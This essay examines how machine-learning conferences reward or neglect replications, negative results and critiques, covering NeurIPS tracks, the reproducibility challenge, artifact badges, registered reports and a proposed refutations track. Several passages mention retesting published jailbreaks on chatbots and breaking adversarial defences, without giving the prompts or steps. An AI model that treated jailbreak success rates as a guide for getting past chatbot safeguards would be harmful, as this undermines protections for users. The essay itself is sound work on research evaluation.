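NeurIPS made a larger change in 2021, when it opened a separate track for datasets and benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models). According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the track's founders, Joaquin Vanschoren and Serena Yeung, thought researchers had too little incentive to publish such work at NeurIPS, and cited the small number of papers on the subject there as evidence.

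The figure for the track's first year comes from Vanschoren and Yeung's *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track Papers*, and the later ones from NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025).

| Year | Submissions to the track | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 484 | 36% |
| 2023 | 987 | – |
| 2024 | 1,820 | 25.3% |
| 2025 | 1,995 | – |

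Submissions to the track quadrupled in four years, while submissions to the main track slightly more than doubled in five. This is good evidence that researchers respond when a conference changes what it rewards. It isn't conclusive, because chatbots became popular in the same period and researchers needed new ways to test them.

NeurIPS found that 84% of the papers accepted to the track in 2025 introduced new datasets. So when NeurIPS stopped expecting a new method, most accepted papers still offered something new. The figure covers only accepted papers, so it can't show whether reviewers rejected papers without new datasets or authors rarely wrote them.

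In a survey of 851 authors, a quarter thought the quality of reviews needed to improve. Some of them complained that reviewers cared more about new methods than about real-world impact, though NeurIPS does not report how many. The track's chairs said its papers are hard to judge because a dataset is rarely "technically incorrect", so most papers get similar, fairly high scores and reviewers have to decide which ones are most valuable. Careful replications would probably cause the same difficulty, and a reviewer who has to choose among sound papers may well favor the most novel ones.

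For 2026, NeurIPS renamed its Datasets and Benchmarks Track the Evaluations & Datasets Track, which now invites negative results, reproductions of earlier evaluations, and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave). Authors don't need to introduce a new model or outperform an old one. NeurIPS tells the track's reviewers that exposing failure modes can count as originality, and that they should cite the earlier work if they criticize a paper for lacking novelty.

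These rules would help some retests more than others. NeurIPS wants papers that improve understanding of evaluation, rather than show that one model outperforms another. A student who reports that 40 of 100 published jailbreaks work on a new chatbot has learned something about the chatbot, but not necessarily about evaluation. She would have a stronger paper if she also found that the usual scoring method counts many harmless answers as successes, because other researchers' results would then need correcting.

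If the share of accepted papers that introduce new datasets stays near 84% in 2026, the new rules widening the track's scope have made little difference to what it publishes.

### Replications at NeurIPS

The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (MLRC) began at ICLR in 2018, when Joelle Pineau invited researchers to choose a published paper, try to reproduce it and report what happened. The University of Amsterdam built a course around the challenge, which gave students a reason to replicate other people's work whether or not the field would give them credit for it. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams noted in 2025 that the challenge still attracted few submissions compared with the main conferences.

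NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* places at least part of the blame on the field's "standard metric of novelty", which does not easily reward replications because they don't offer new designs or record scores. The challenge's organisers have run eight editions, so their opinion carries some weight, although they also have an interest in promoting replications.

The organisers have tried to remedy this by giving the papers more recognition. They first published them in ReScience, a journal for replications, and moved to TMLR in 2023. They arranged for authors to present posters at NeurIPS, and in 2025 they held their own conference at Princeton. In 2026 the challenge became an official NeurIPS track, which the organisers describe as the first track dedicated to such work at a major machine-learning conference.

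NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* invites confirmations of earlier results as well as failures to reproduce them. A team that repeats a well-known experiment and gets the same answer therefore has somewhere to present it, whereas the main track's category for negative results requires them to be surprising. Authors must first get their replication accepted by TMLR. A committee then checks whether it suits the reproducibility track, but doesn't repeat the full review.

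The organisers found that the most insightful submissions tested a paper's claims in new settings or discovered something further, and over the years they changed the programme to encourage such work. A plain replication is eligible, but a submission that adds something new may do better.

The call covers papers that leading machine-learning conferences and journals have published since 2025. A student could repeat a recent jailbreak study on a newer chatbot and submit the result as a test of whether the study's findings generalise. Her work would be harder to fit within the call if the jailbreaks came from a 2023 paper, or if she tested a safety claim that a developer had made only in a system card. The committee may still have some room to accept such work, because the call also lists the reproducibility of AI systems as a topic.

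NeurIPS describes the track as an experiment and planned to tell authors its decisions on 7 October 2026. The number of papers in its first year will be a poor measure of the incentive's effect, because the track also accepts replications that TMLR certified before NeurIPS announced the track. A better measure would be whether researchers submit more replications to TMLR in 2027.

### Checking a paper's code

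Some conferences organise part of the checking themselves. At MLSys, a conference on the engineering of machine-learning systems, volunteers check whether the artifact behind a paper, usually its code and data, is public, works and reproduces the results. They can anonymously ask the authors for help. In 2026 they had a month to do this. The conference awards badges to papers whose artifacts pass. USENIX Security and other security conferences run similar schemes.

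These volunteers don't write papers about the results they replicate, so they don't have to convince anyone that a replication is original, but they also earn little credit. The badge goes to the original paper, which gives its authors a reason to share working code, but a student still has little reason to make a career of checking it.

Artifact review also misses some errors. A volunteer who ran the unmodified code for the defence Sabre might have reproduced the reported results and awarded a badge, although Carlini broke the defence by changing one line. Volunteers could not reliably reproduce a test of a commercial chatbot that has since changed, either.

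### Deciding before the results are known

Psychologists have gone further by taking results out of the decision to publish. For a registered report, researchers submit their question and methods before they collect data. If reviewers approve the plan, the journal promises to publish the study whatever the results.

Lee reports that in a 2021 study, Anne Scheel and colleagues found positive results in 96% of 152 standard psychology papers, compared with 44% of 71 registered reports. Researchers choose the format themselves, so the studies may have differed from the start, although Lee calls the comparison a controlled test. Someone confident of a positive result has less need of a journal's promise to publish. Researchers may also prefer registered reports for replications of findings they already doubt.

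Unpublished failures are unlikely to explain the whole gap. If 100 standard studies had the same success rate as the registered reports, 44 would succeed and 56 would fail. If journals published every success, only about two of the failures could appear in print for the positive share to reach 96%. Lee cites an estimate that researchers never wrote up about two-thirds of the null results from experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation. At that rate, about 19 of the 56 failures would remain, and the positive share would be 70%.

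Rejections by journals could account for some of the remaining difference. Flexible analysis could too, since the author of a standard paper can try several analyses and report the one that worked, while a registered plan limits her to the analysis she described in advance. The rest may come from differences in the questions researchers chose to study. Journals could separate these causes by randomly assigning approved studies to one format or the other, though many authors would object.

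If the estimate about unwritten studies is even roughly right for machine learning too, most of the field's null results never reach a reviewer, and counting rejected papers would miss most of them.

Machine-learning conferences have barely tried preregistration. NeurIPS held workshops on it in 2020 and 2021, but Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams describe them as small and note that AI venues don't require authors to register their experiments. They add that researchers in other fields generally recommend preregistration, even though it can cause stress and lengthen projects.

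Registration would be harder to enforce in machine learning than in psychology. A psychologist may need months to recruit participants, but a student can often try a set of jailbreaks in an afternoon. The student could run the test first and submit a plan for it only if she liked the result.

Still, a registered report would let reviewers approve the list of jailbreaks and the scoring method before the student retested the chatbot. She could then publish her result whether five jailbreaks worked or 60. If the developer replaced the chatbot during the review, she could apply the approved plan to the new version.

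### A proposed track for refutations

Schaeffer and colleagues want conferences to open a track for "refutations and critiques". They prefer this name to "reproducibility" because a reproducible result can still mislead people. For example, several prominent papers concluded that AI models would quickly deteriorate as they learned from text and images produced by earlier models. They reached this conclusion by assuming that each new model would learn only from the output of the one before it. Critics showed that models deteriorate little or not at all when their training data also include human work. Replicating the original experiments would have confirmed their results without testing the assumption behind them.

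Under the proposal, reviewers would judge whether a critique is rigorous, addresses a paper's central claims, is constructive and matters to the field. They would also check that the criticised authors had a chance to respond. Conferences might have to give up double-blind review for some submissions, because a critic may need to cite her public exchanges with those authors. Conferences would link each accepted critique to the paper it discusses, so readers of the original could find it.

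Schaeffer and his colleagues wrote a sample submission critiquing a paper that ICLR had selected for an oral presentation in 2025. They re-examined its evidence, ran more experiments with its code and concluded that the evidence didn't support the paper's central claim. They stand by the critique but ask readers to treat it mainly as an example of what the track would receive.

They consider three objections:

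- **Main tracks already accept important refutations.** They agree that this happens, but argue that reviewers are often indifferent to the paper under criticism and sometimes have ties to its authors. They acknowledge relying partly on anecdotes and personal experience.
- **The track would encourage petty or hostile submissions.** They would reject papers that pick at minor details, and they would let the criticised authors reply.
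- **The refutations could be wrong.** They give the example of a team that claimed to have shown that a defence called "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" was not robust. The team later found errors in its own experiments and revised its claims. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest strict review, perhaps with several rounds of discussion, and a special role for the original authors.

The replies to the second and third objections are reasonable, though they would add work to each review. The reply to the first would need better evidence, such as acceptance rates for refutations and new methods with similar soundness scores.

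The proposal would also preserve some of the bias it is meant to correct. Reviewers would judge a critique partly by how influential the criticised paper is and how much the critique changes people's minds. This is a sensible way to use limited space, but a team that tested a famous paper and found it sound would score badly. Readers might then hear only about the tests a famous paper failed.

The proposal appeared in NeurIPS's 2025 position paper track, a pilot that received nearly 700 submissions (NeurIPS, 2025). Accepting a position paper doesn't commit a conference to the paper's recommendation, and no leading machine-learning conference appears to have opened a refutations track by October 2026. The nearest equivalent is the MLRC track, which accepts failed replications but requires reproducibility to be a paper's central focus, so a critique of an unrealistic assumption would fit less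 easily.

### What language models could change

Lee's main argument for publishing failures, made in April 2026, is that language models have made them easy to find. Researchers used to have good reason not to publish them, because finding a record of someone else's failed attempt could take more effort than trying again. Lee also worries that models trained mostly on successful studies will overestimate how likely new ideas are to work and review papers too leniently.

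He has some evidence for the part about training. In a 2025 study he cites, chemists improved a language model's predictions by including failed reactions in its training data. He acknowledges that his main claims are untested. He proposes giving language models the plans of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials and asking how likely each was to succeed. He expects the models to overestimate the chances of the trials that failed, and to do better when they are also given records of related failures.

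If Lee is right about searching, where a retest appears will matter less to readers. A hospital's staff could ask a language model what is known about a chatbot, and the model might find a student's result on her own website as easily as a paper at NeurIPS. The student would still want to publish at NeurIPS, because an employer reading her CV cares where she published.

AI could also reduce the work of replicating papers. In *Croissant Tasks*, Benjelloun, Martins Bianco and colleagues (2026) argue that checking results by hand takes too much effort to do on a large scale, and they propose a standard way of describing experiments that software can act on. Vanschoren, a co-author, helped found the NeurIPS datasets track. NeurIPS also invites MLRC submissions that use AI to replicate papers or that assess tools for doing so. Both the proposal and the invitation show that researchers expect automation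 to help, but neither measures how much time or money it saves.

Students might not choose replication even if it took less time. In the earlier invented example, a retest became a better choice than a new method once it took less than a month, even though reviewers usually rejected it. But AI agents can also help with new methods. If they halved the time for both projects, the student would have the same reason as before to prefer the new method.

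Reviewers would also have to read the extra papers. NeurIPS forbids reviewers in its evaluations track to use language models or AI agents. If authors can produce replications in days while reviewers still take weeks, the shortage of reviewers will become the main obstacle.

### Whether a separate track carries enough prestige

A new track can make replications easier to publish without making them much more rewarding. In the same invented example, a retest earned 4 units of credit and a new method 10, and the retest was the better choice if reviewers accepted a quarter of both. It would no longer be the better choice if publishing in a separate track reduced its credit by more than a sixth. If the track accepted 36% of submissions, as the datasets track did in its first year, the retest could lose about 40% of its credit and still be the better choice. A less prestigious track can therefore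 encourage replications if it is easier to get into, but a high acceptance rate may itself lower the track's prestige.

The NeurIPS datasets track avoided this by becoming as selective as the main track. In 2024 it accepted 25.3% of submissions, while the main track accepted 25.8%, and papers from both appear in the conference's proceedings. The chairs brought the two tracks' standards closer together to protect the datasets track's reputation. The disadvantage is that reviewers may also apply the main track's preferences, as the complaints about methodological novelty suggest.

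The MLRC track has kept its own purpose but has a weaker connection to the conference. Its papers belong to TMLR's proceedings, not NeurIPS's. NeurIPS 2026 is meeting in Sydney, Atlanta and Paris, but authors in the MLRC track can present only in Sydney. An employer who knows the field well may not mind that a replication appeared in TMLR, which NeurIPS calls a "high-prestige" venue. Researchers also present ordinary TMLR papers at NeurIPS, where they make up 64 of the 88 papers in the 2026 journal track. But a university that counts only papers in leading conferences' proceedings would give an MLRC replication no credit.

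Conferences can't solve this alone because, as Lee accepts, researchers will remain under the same pressure unless hiring and promotion committees begin to value published failures. Committees could start before any new conference track exists, for example by asking applicants to describe one result they checked and what others did differently because of it.

A conference could also accept replications into its main track but give reviewers separate instructions for them. NeurIPS already does this for negative results, though it requires them to be highly original. A replication category without that requirement would give authors the same CV credit as a new method. Area chairs would then have to choose between careful confirmations and promising new ideas, and some would probably still choose the new ideas.
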